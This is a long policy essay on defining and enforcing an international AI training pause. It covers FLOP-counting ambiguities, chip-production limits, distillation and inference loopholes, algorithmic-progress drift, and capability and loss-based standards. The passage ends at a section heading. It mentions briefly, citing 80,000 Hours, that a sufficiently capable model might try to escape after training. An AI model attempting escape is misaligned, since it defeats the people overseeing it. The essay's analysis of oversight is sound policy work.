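Human inspectors could do some of this work instead. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with read-only access to code, work logs, internal messages and records of what the chips are doing. The main advantage is that this might make limits on post-training enforceable. In a large data centre, a post-training run of 10^23 FLOP can finish within hours and is easy to miss among other work, but an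 inspector who reads the engineers' messages may still learn about it. The main drawback is that each government would have to let the other's inspectors see much of its most valuable technology, which a compute limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Which operations count?

MIRI acknowledges that counting FLOP still involves technical ambiguities and needs more work. Some of these ambiguities are large enough to affect whether a training run is legal.

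A chip's speed depends partly on the precision of the numbers it uses. Chips can work with 16-bit numbers or with shorter, less exact 8-bit ones, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit format. If 1,000 H100s run for 20 days at 40% utilisation, they perform about 7 × 10^23 operations in 16-bit format, which the treaty body could approve, or 1.4 × 10^24 in 8-bit format, which the draft forbids. An inspector who knows only the number of chips and the running time can't tell which format was used. MIRI's figure of 730 days is ambiguous for the same reason. It fits 16-bit numbers at full speed, but also 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues assumed when they estimated the cost of training runs. Some chips can also calculate with whole numbers, and a literal limit on "floating-point operations" wouldn't cover those calculations.

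Repeated calculations are another source of error. To save memory, training software often deletes intermediate results and recalculates them later. The chips may then perform about eight operations per parameter for each token, where the usual formula counts six. Counting the operations the chips performed would then give nearly 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that is 8 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula.

Whether to count discarded work matters more. Suppose a developer trains a model for 6 × 10^23 FLOP, finds a problem, returns to a checkpoint saved at 4 × 10^23 and trains for another 5 × 10^23. The steps that led to the final model add up to 9 × 10^23 FLOP, but the chips have performed 1.1 × 10^24. Developers also do trial runs to choose settings for the main run. Excluding all failed and trial runs would give developers a reason to label useful work as a failure, while including them would mean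 that a hardware fault could push a run over the limit.

Synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes for another to learn from, makes it unclear where a training run begins. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a new model with 50 billion parameters on that text takes another 3 × 10^23. The training alone is well under the ban, but the total of 1.1 × 10^24 is over it. If the treaty counts the compute used to write the text, developers could ask whether it also counts text that a chatbot wrote for a customer last year and somebody has since put online. If the treaty doesn't count the writing, a developer can use as much compute as it likes to improve the text.

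The post-training limit has a similar gap unless it applies to the total for each model. A developer could run ten sessions of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, each under the limit of 10^23, and use nine times the limit in total.

Negotiators could settle all of these questions by choosing a counting method, but each method weakens one of the advantages that made compute attractive. A broad count would include every operation on every chip involved in developing the model. Inspectors can see the chips, but the developer can't know the total in advance because it can't predict how many restarts it will need. A narrow count would use only the final model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. The developer knows that figure before it starts, but inspectors have to take the developer's word for more of it, and more compute falls outside the limit. Under a broad count, a cautious developer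 could allow for restarts by planning runs at half the limit, but few would want to, because a larger run usually produces a better model.

### Moving the line to chip production

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which would restrict chip manufacturing rather than training runs. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviewed two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both of the University of California, Berkeley. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but lack some operations needed for training. Holliday suggested a pause of perhaps ten years. Another co-author, Krueger (2026), called for an indefinite one in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*. He argued that inference-only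 chips would be no use for advancing AI even if they were stolen or smuggled abroad.

Chip factories are easier to inspect than data centres because there are far fewer of them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, note that shipping each machine takes 20 lorries and three cargo planes, and that ASML depends on a single German supplier for its mirrors. Inspectors can watch a few factories continuously, without having to count operations.

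Someone has to decide which chips count as inference-only. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that owners could probably convert some of today's specialised inference chips to training without much effort. Future chips would have to be deliberately designed to train poorly, which the report estimated would take one to four years. Until someone specifies how slowly a chip must train to count as inference-only, "training-capable" is closer to a standard than it looks.

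A chip with one model built permanently into its circuits comes closest to being clearly inference-only. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes an existing one, Taalas's HC1, which contains a small language model with 8 billion parameters. Taalas claimed that the chip ran this model 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200, but nobody had published an independent test. Even the HC1 has some memory for adapters, small sets of extra parameters produced by fine-tuning, so its owner can still change how the built-in model behaves. Holliday said that inference-only chips could be set up to accept only models that had passed safety standards. Someone would then have to judge whether models met those standards, much as under a capability standard.

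The proposal also does nothing by itself about the training-capable chips that already exist. Owners would phase them out as replacements became available, and until then inspectors would have to find them and check what they were doing, as under MIRI's draft. Fithian told Nautilus that the tools for this were still in development. He expected most owners to declare their chips, because a business that hides $10 million worth of computers from the tax authorities loses a large deduction. This is a good argument about companies, but it doesn't apply to secret government projects, because governments don't need tax deductions.

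Krueger says that the researchers' analysis suggests governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. That could be enough to enforce a pause meant to keep everyone from passing today's frontier, but still be far too little to enforce MIRI's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. For every 10 million chips in the world, the missing 0.1% would be 10,000. Fithian estimated that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. With 10,000 chips of the same kind, a secret project would need at least 40 to 60 months to do as much computing, although better training methods would shorten that. If the 10,000 chips were H100s, they could exceed MIRI's limit in three days.

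Stopping production has one advantage that a limit on training lacks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that the world's compute keeps growing even if everyone obeys a pause, so a country that later cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner. Under a hardwired pause, the stock of chips suitable for cheating would shrink instead. In the English version of their article, published by Mint, Eichengreen and his co-authors also argue that model-specific chips sell poorly today because new models replace old ones so quickly, and that a pause would remove this drawback. They would let scientists use training-capable chips for declared research in internationally run "preserves", which would need their own inspectors.

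Control over factories could also weaken. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a factory for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today. If a dangerous model came to need less computing, simpler chips would be enough to train it, and a secret factory might become feasible. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post announcing that paper, suggests that every policy of this kind may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments can no longer enforce it.

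## How does a compute limit come apart from the danger it stands for?

An inspector who counts every operation correctly still learns only how much compute went into a model. A pause would forbid large training runs because they tend to produce capable models, but that link can weaken in two ways. The first is substitution, where developers rearrange their work to get more capability out of the compute the law allows them. The second is drift, where training methods improve from year to year, so a fixed limit permits increasingly strong models even if nobody is trying to get around it.

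### Getting more from the permitted compute

The simplest response to a limit of 10^25 FLOP is to train with 9.9 × 10^24, which is legal and which no counting rule can prevent. Lawmakers therefore have to assume that every serious developer will train right up to the limit, and set it low enough that they could accept that.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine other ways to stay under a threshold. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, add parameters to a smaller one, train a new model with help from an old one, or give the finished model more computing time per task.

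Fine-tuning or enlarging a model splits its training across several runs. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP, and a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24, adds parameters, and trains the result with 6 × 10^24 more. If the law counts each run separately, both are legal, although the final model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A well-drafted rule prevents this by adding up all the training in a model's ancestry, no matter who did it or when. But such a rule allows almost no further training on a model that is already near the limit. If a company has published a model trained with 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP, a hospital that fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^22 breaks the law. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by giving post-training a separate allowance.

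Distillation means training a small model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities but took only 3% of the compute. A counting rule can add the teacher's compute to the student's, but inspectors then have the same difficulty finding out which model wrote the text as they do with other synthetic data.

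How much distillation matters depends on the purpose of the pause. Epoch AI points out that distillation lets developers reproduce existing capabilities with less compute, but doesn't by itself give them access to higher ones. It is therefore a smaller problem for a pause meant to keep everyone from passing today's frontier than for one meant to stop today's capabilities from spreading. Developers could distill any of the existing models that MIRI's draft leaves in use into new models trained with less compute than its limit.

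### GPT-5 and the move to post-training

OpenAI's GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search, even though it probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives this estimate for the two models, with GPT-4.5 having come out earlier the same year. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly 100 times as large as their predecessors, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that another such step would have put GPT-5's pretraining at 10^27 FLOP.

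Epoch AI attributes this to post-training. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, and post-training became much more productive. Epoch supposes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give the same performance after only $20 million of pretraining, which would reduce the total from $202 million to $22 million.

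A well-drafted rule would include post-training in the total so that developers couldn't hide work there. But a count of operations would not reflect the change in this illustration, because the amount of post-training is the same in both cases and only the technique is better. Lawmakers could count each post-training operation as, say, ten, but the right weight would change with the technique, and someone would have to keep estimating it, as with the larger tables that Diver found laborious.

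The example has limits as evidence. Epoch had to estimate the compute for both models, and it counted only the final training runs. It thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, so a rule that counted all development compute might have recorded an increase. Epoch also expected the fall to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the total. Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra suggests that very large runs have returned. Still, a pause would be in force during the kind of period that GPT-5 illustrates, because developers who can't make their training runs larger have a strong reason to look for better methods.

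### Inference falls outside a training limit

Giving a finished model more time to think, or running many copies and choosing the best answer, takes no training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that all existing legal thresholds attach duties to training but not to inference. It adds that even the most detailed proposal for counting cumulative compute leaves out inference and treats enforcement for inference as an open problem. A better definition of "training" doesn't help, because the developer isn't training anything. The hardwired pause wouldn't help either, because factories would go on making inference chips.

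Extra inference has diminishing returns. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many current techniques reach a plateau, so someone who ran a model of GPT-4's level with 100,000 times the usual inference compute might not be able to use most of it. Getting past the plateau takes substantial research, often including post-training that teaches the model to use the extra time. The article therefore suggests a lower threshold for models with that kind of post-training, for example 10^24 FLOP where the main threshold is 10^26. This would cover some models that inference could lift above the main threshold. But an inspector couldn't tell from the number of operations whether a round of post-training had prepared the model for long inference or had only changed something else, such as how polite it is.

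### How fast a fixed limit loosens

Suppose that training methods improve by a factor of g each year, so that a developer who needed 10^25 FLOP to reach some level of capability needs 10^25 ÷ g a year later. Effective compute is the amount the developer would have needed with the methods of the starting date. If the law fixes the limit at L, then after t years it permits

effective compute = L × g^t

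The researchers who have tried to measure g disagree widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the standard paper from 2024, put it at about 3. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) arrived at 16 or 60, depending on how its author averaged the data. For a limit of 10^25 FLOP, two years have the following effect:

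| Yearly gain (g) | Time for the required compute to halve | Effective compute permitted after two years | Actual compute needed after two years for what first took 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 16 | 3 months | 2.6 × 10^27 | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 60 | 2 months | 3.6 × 10^28 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

At the lowest rate, the limit has become nine times as loose. At the highest rate, a developer could reproduce the original 10^25 model with a run so small that MIRI's draft wouldn't require approval for it.

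Lawmakers can prepare for drift by setting the limit well below the point where they think the danger begins. If the compute needed to reach that danger falls by a factor of g each year, a limit set lower by a factor of m has a margin that lasts log m ÷ log g years. A hundredfold margin lasts 4.2 years if g is 3, 2.6 years if it is 6, and just over a year if it is 60. Even if g is only 3, the margin would have to be about 59,000-fold to last through the ten-year pause that Holliday suggested.

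### Why the estimates of g differ

The 2024 figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pretraining, so it leaves out most of the gains from reasoning techniques. Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites Amodei's guess of about 4 in 2025 and a separate study of prices that arrived at 3.

Ho and colleagues used later models and more kinds of ability. They put 179 models on a single capability scale, using scores from 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They then assumed that

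capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability improves with more compute, and b is the quality of the training methods and data. If b rises by 0.297 in a year, log compute can fall by 0.297 ÷ k without any loss of capability. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, whose members share a training recipe but differ in size. The average k was 0.168, so the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models alone would give a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models alone would give 20. Across the three generations, they give a range from 1, which means no gain, to 50.

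Scher, the MIRI researcher behind the highest estimates, did not use this formula. For each of several levels of capability, he found the models that had reached it with the least compute and drew a line through them to see how fast the requirement was falling. The yearly fall ranged from twofold at one level to 30,000-fold at another. The median was 16-fold, and an average weighted by his own judgement was about 60-fold, but his overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200. A critic in the comments called the method unreliable but predicted a fall of about thirteenfold over the following year.

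The two approaches also measure different things. Scher measured how fast others catch up with a capability that already exists, when they can learn from the first model's outputs and know that the goal is achievable. Ho and colleagues wanted to measure the rate of improvement at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to copy, so they excluded models known to be distilled. Scher's figure may also be too high because newer models often do better on benchmarks than in real work, and many of them use more compute at inference, which he didn't count.

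A drafter needs the catch-up rate if the pause is meant to keep existing capabilities from spreading, but the frontier rate is closer to what she needs if it is meant to keep anyone from going beyond the frontier. In Epoch AI's newsletter, a researcher who worked on both the 2024 estimate and the estimate of 6 later gave his best guess as a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. At his best guess, a fixed compute limit would loosen by a factor of 100 over two years, and his range implies a factor anywhere from 4 to 2,500.

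### Would methods improve as fast under a limit?

The calculation assumes that g stays the same when runs stop growing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give a reason to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models with and without particular innovations to see how much compute each saved. Even after allowing for innovations they couldn't test, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. The 2024 estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

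They argue that most of the difference comes from innovations that help more as runs get larger, mainly the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Some of what looks like a steady improvement in methods may therefore come from companies using the same few methods in ever larger runs.

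A fixed limit would stop that growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as developers have enough training compute to exploit them. Once developers no longer had enough, a limit would stop better algorithms from raising capability any further. Gundlach and colleagues list regulatory restrictions among the things that could slow algorithmic progress, partly because researchers may not recognise a good method until they try it in a large run.

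This is encouraging for supporters of a compute limit, but the evidence is limited. Epoch AI objects that the conclusions extrapolate five orders of magnitude, from experiments that used at most 10^18 FLOP to training runs of 10^23. It also observes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data explains this more easily. The values of g in the table may be too high during a pause, but it would be reckless to assume that g would fall to 1.

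### Is compute a cost or a warning?

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, gave an economic explanation of drift in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional. Some laws regulate companies by size. The Dodd-Frank Act, for example, treats American banks differently depending on how much capital they hold. Banks generally want to grow, so they don't usually shrink to avoid the law. But compute is an expense that companies would try to reduce even if no law mentioned it, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

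Ball pointed to an open model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly one-eighteenth of the parameters. He also described a method from the Japanese company Sakana AI for merging existing models, which takes very little compute and produced a model that scored better than either parent. A rule could add the parents' compute together, but then a merged model might be illegal even if it was hardly better than its parents.

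He concluded that regulators face a dilemma. If they raise the threshold to follow the frontier, it covers only the largest companies, and smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities below it. If they leave it alone, it eventually covers much of the industry. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. That would be too many for a law aimed at the few most advanced models. But a pause aimed at a fixed level of danger might need to stop many of them, since each would be more capable than a model trained with the same compute today.

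Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, also from 2024, defends thresholds as an early warning. Frontier models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in them first. Regulators could set a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what they expected GPT-5 to need, test every model above it, and raise it if they found nothing dangerous. Without a threshold, they would have to test thousands of models that plainly pose no risk, at a cost many startups couldn't afford. The essay says compute alone shouldn't determine whether a company may release a model.

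Later events make the proposed threshold look less reliable. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. A threshold at five times GPT-4's compute would have seemed cautious when people expected GPT-5 to use 100 times as much, but it would have missed most of those models. The essay anticipated this kind of problem and suggested that laws could also count reinforcement learning or inference, or cover any model as capable as those above the threshold, though it called this last clause "a bit of a fudge".

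Ball and Transformer disagree more about the purpose of a threshold than about compute, and a ban relies on the threshold more heavily than either of them had in mind. If a threshold used as an early warning wrongly includes a harmless model, the developer has to run a test, but a ban would stop the training. If the early warning misses a dangerous model, a second filter may still catch it, but under a simple ban the training would be lawful. A ban also strengthens the incentive that Ball described. A company that only has to report a larger run can use its efficiency gains for that run and file the paperwork, but if the larger run is forbidden, it can use those gains only to make better models below the limit. Transformer's defence therefore supports using compute to decide which runs deserve attention, but gives little support to a fixed limit that alone determines what is forbidden.

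### Lowering the limit on a schedule

Lawmakers could respond to drift by lowering the limit as methods improve. If methods improve sixfold each year, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would fall to 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two. They could publish every figure at the start, so developers would still know in advance what the law allowed. Ball's dilemma and Transformer's proposal both omit this option because they are based on a threshold that stays fixed or rises. The Transformer essay mentions that regulators might have to lower the threshold in the long term, but leaves that debate aside.

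The schedule will be wrong if it assumes the wrong rate of improvement. If methods actually improve threefold a year, the limit will be four times too low after two years, and if they improve sixteenfold a year, it will be seven times too high. Gundlach and colleagues' findings also suggest that methods improve more slowly for small runs than for large ones. If so, a schedule based on the rate measured at the frontier will make the limit too strict as it comes down.

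A lower limit is also harder to enforce. If MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP fell at the same sixfold rate, it would reach 10^22 after about 2.6 years. A cluster too small for governments to monitor reliably could do that much computing within weeks. Lowering the limit on a schedule can keep it below the dangerous level only while inspectors can still find runs of that size. In the first few years, a schedule could make up for a good deal of drift, so the claim in *Beyond the Threshold* that moving thresholds cannot solve the problem is too strong for that period.

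### Restricting research into better methods

Lawmakers could try to slow the drift, as MIRI's draft does by restricting research into training methods. If this reduced g from 6 to 2, the limit would loosen fourfold in two years instead of 36-fold. Every other part of the definition would then be easier to maintain.

A research ban would also be hard to define. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for much of what people call algorithmic progress. A ban on new algorithms would leave developers free to filter their text more carefully or commission better examples. A ban on better data would be very broad, since correcting errors in a medical database could count. Whatever the wording, someone would have to judge which projects the ban covered, so a supposedly precise compute limit would depend on a standard for research.

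Small experiments are also easy to hide, but they may not be enough to find better methods, because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, making this point. If developers need large tests to tell good methods from bad ones, the compute limit already prevents some of the research that a research ban would. But a pause on training leaves existing models running, and companies could use them to do research. If AI systems became good enough at finding new methods, g could rise during the pause.

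### Attaching duties to companies

A law could also regulate every training run by developers above a certain size, such as companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on computing for research and development. Those developers couldn't escape the law by dividing a project into smaller runs or labelling useful work as a failed experiment. A spending measure would have risen even as GPT-5's training compute fell, since Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Ball's objection to compute thresholds is weaker against a spending threshold, because companies want to grow.

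A company-based trigger determines which companies must obey, but not what training they may do. If the law forbids large companies to train anything, it stops their spam filters as well as their next flagship models. If it forbids only their dangerous training, it still needs a definition of "dangerous", which was the original problem. A developer can also avoid the trigger by dividing its work between subsidiaries, though a rule that treats companies under common control as one would mostly prevent this.

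Drift affects this trigger too. If a training run costs $100 million today and g is 6, an equivalent run will cost $2.8 million in two years, even if chips get no cheaper. A newcomer could pay for that while staying far below a billion-dollar threshold. The danger would spread to small developers more slowly if large ones kept their methods secret, but even then, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) expects smaller developers to catch up in the long run unless shared progress stops altogether. A company-based trigger is therefore best suited to the early part of a pause, when only a few developers can afford a dangerous run.

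### Letting an official change the figure

A legislature could let an official revise the limit as evidence comes in. She could correct a bad estimate of g much faster than the legislature could amend the law or two governments could renegotiate a treaty. But she would have to use judgement to choose each new figure, and that might turn the rule back into a standard.

Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. If an official announces in March that the limit will be 5 × 10^24 FLOP from September, a developer planning an October run knows what is legal before it begins. The limit is therefore a rule for the developer, even though the official applies a standard when she decides what figure reflects the danger. But if she can revise the limit without notice, or after seeing a particular company's plans, the developer can't rely on the published figure and won't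 know whether a run is legal until she has decided about it.

Runs already under way are a harder case, since they can last for months. Suppose a developer starts a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP under a limit of 10^25, and halfway through, the official lowers the limit to 5 × 10^24. If the new limit applies to the run, no developer can start a long run confident of being allowed to finish it. If it doesn't, developers will hurry to start large runs whenever they expect a cut. A fair compromise might let existing runs continue only if the developer declared them before the official proposed the change, but this would still allow some runs that the official now considers dangerous.

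The legislature could tell her to adjust the limit only for measured improvements in efficiency, much as some governments adjust pensions for inflation, but she would still have wide discretion. Statisticians have a settled way to measure prices, while estimates of g run from 3 to 60. After two years, an official who believed the lowest estimate would set the limit 400 times higher than one who believed the highest. Companies also keep many of their best methods secret, so she would depend on them for much of the evidence. To constrain her, the law would also have to name the method of measurement and cap how far she could move the limit in one year.

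For two rival governments, this discretion brings back the dispute about trust that a number was supposed to avoid. They would have to agree on who the official should be, or on a committee in which each side had a veto. A veto wouldn't preserve the original bargain, because if the committee deadlocked, the figure would stay the same while the limit loosened by a factor of g each year. That would favour whichever side wanted to train more powerful models.

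That is a strong reason to make tightening easier than loosening. The law could lower the limit automatically at a modest rate, such as threefold a year, unless both governments agreed to hold it steady. Lowering the limit too far is also the easier mistake to correct. Developers would lose time and money, but the official could raise the limit again. If she leaves it too high, someone may train and copy a dangerous model, and no later revision can undo that. Delay also weakens the limit, since at a yearly gain of 6 it loosens almost two and a half times during a six-month decision.

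Such a bias has drawbacks. Under a pause, nobody can lawfully train a model above the limit to show that it would have been safe, so evidence for loosening will be much scarcer than evidence for tightening. An official is also more likely to be blamed for a disaster than for a medical model that nobody was allowed to build, and would probably lean towards caution even if the law didn't require it. If every false alarm lowered the limit permanently, the limit would eventually forbid a lot of harmless work and fall below the size of run that inspectors can detect. One way to reduce this risk would be to let the official make an emergency cut that lapses after six months unless both governments confirm it, although a developer who expected them to disagree could wait for the cut to lapse.

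## Can anyone know before training that a model will be too capable?

A compute limit loosens as training methods improve, because compute is only correlated with danger. A capability standard avoids this problem by restricting the dangerous ability itself. A law that forbids training any model that can shut down a power grid without human help applies whether the developer used 10^26 FLOP or 10^24, and whether the ability came from pretraining, distillation or fine-tuning.

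In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and capability a better one. In theory they would rather limit risk itself, for example by capping how much an AI system may increase the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. But they think risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They therefore propose choosing an acceptable level of risk, tracing the ways a model could lead to harm, and working out the capability at which the risk would become too high. Developers would then test for that capability. They would use the result to trigger extra safety measures, which is less demanding than using it to justify a ban.

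### From a named ability to a comparison with people

Some capability standards name one ability, such as helping someone make a new biological weapon. Even a single ability needs a careful definition, because a biology textbook also gives some help. The drafter has to specify who is being helped, how much the help improves their chances, and what baseline the improvement is measured against.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes OpenAI's internal policy on dangerous capabilities, which tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" in an area if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The policy requires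 safeguards at these levels and doesn't forbid training, but a ban could use the same definitions.

Other standards compare a model with people in general. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". A limit like this could cover dangers that nobody has thought to list. But models already do better than most people at some mental tasks and worse at others, so somebody has to choose the tasks and decide whether to compare the model with an average adult or a leading expert. OpenAI would also let the limits change as human capabilities grow, so they may rise if people get better at their work by using AI. The company accepts that interpreting such standards will take some judgement.

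### The model comes before the evidence

Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. This is a small problem for a law about releasing models, because the developer can test the model before releasing it. It is a much bigger problem for a ban on training, because the forbidden model already exists by the time anyone can prove that the developer broke the law. 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that gives career advice, points out that hackers could then steal the model, or it might try to escape if it were capable enough.

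Existing legal duties also mostly apply after training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses risks under American and European law. The assessments cover models deployed outside the company and, in some cases, inside it.

The ban could instead forbid training that is *likely* to produce the ability, much as traffic law forbids reckless driving even when nobody gets hurt. Someone then has to choose the probability above which a run is forbidden. Suppose developers propose ten runs, each with an independent 10% chance of producing a forbidden model. A licensing board that refuses any run with a chance above 5% stops all ten, though on average nine of them would not have produced one. If the board refuses only runs with a chance above 50%, it allows all ten, and the chance that at least one produces a forbidden model is 65%. The board faces this tradeoff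 even if its forecasts are accurate, and real forecasts would be less accurate.

### What developers can predict

Developers are best at predicting a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. For each token in the text, the training software calculates the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these numbers, and a lower loss is better.

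Loss falls fairly smoothly as training runs get larger. Developers fit a curve called a scaling law to the results of small runs, and extend it to a large one. A simple version is

loss = E + A ÷ C^α

where C is training compute, E is the part of the text that no model could predict, and A and α come from fitting the curve. Suppose a model reaches a loss of 0.90 with 10^24 FLOP and 0.80 with 10^25. If E is 0.6, the rest of the loss has fallen by a third, from 0.30 to 0.20, and another third would bring the total to 0.733 at 10^26. Nobody knows the true value of E, but that hardly matters over one step. If E is 0.5, the prediction is 0.725.

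OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes how the company successfully predicted the model's final loss from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes limits based on this measure. Developers would agree not to train a model below a certain loss until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki gave the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. The third column below converts them into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens, assuming natural logarithms.

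| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

A limit on loss has some of the advantages of a compute limit, since the developer can forecast loss before training and measure it during the run. Unlike a compute limit, it wouldn't loosen when pretraining methods improved, because better methods would lower the loss.

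A limit on loss would miss improvements from post-training, however. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's chart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved in that time. Scores are also hard to compare between companies, which divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 only because its model used OpenAI's tokens and OpenAI gave it access to the test data.

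### From loss to abilities

The range in the last row of the table is a problem for a capability standard. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" there but doesn't know what they will be. He also says it wasn't clear beforehand that the earlier abilities would appear where they did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, said more bluntly in a reply quoted by thezvi that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear where.

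One reason a dangerous capability can seem to appear suddenly is that many dangerous tasks have a lot of steps. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds in 8% of attempts, and at 99% in 61%. Steady improvement on the steps therefore looks like a sudden jump in the ability to complete the attack. An evaluator who tests only whole attacks will see small models fail almost every time and learn very little, so it is better to measure success on each step and extrapolate from that. But the evaluator has to know what the steps are, and a real model may find a shorter route or recover from its mistakes.

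Small models give useful forecasts of larger models' performance on some tasks. The GPT-4 report described how OpenAI predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It also gave a counterexample, a reasoning task on which models had been getting worse as they got larger until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Programming problems with short, checkable answers are a favourable case for forecasting, so success there is weak evidence that anyone could forecast a model's ability to plan a novel attack.

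A forecast of a model's abilities based on its size can also be too high. GPT-4.5 was a very large model, but according to Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. A regulator who assumed that abilities grow with size might have banned GPT-4.5 because of skills it did not have.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* announced that the company was planning as though each new model could reach the High level of cybersecurity capability. That forecast came true in February 2026, when OpenAI released the first model it treated as High. This was a sensible way to prepare safeguards, because preparing too early does fairly little harm. But the forecast would be a poor basis for a ban, because it covered every new model and couldn't identify which one would reach High.

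A regulator could test such forecasts by making developers file a probability for each capability level before every large run, then scoring those probabilities afterwards. It would take a long time to learn how good the forecasts are. With ten frontier runs a year, each given a 10% chance of crossing a certain level, about five would cross it in five years if the forecasts were right, and about ten if the true chance were 20%. Luck could explain a good part of that difference.

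### Testing a half-trained model

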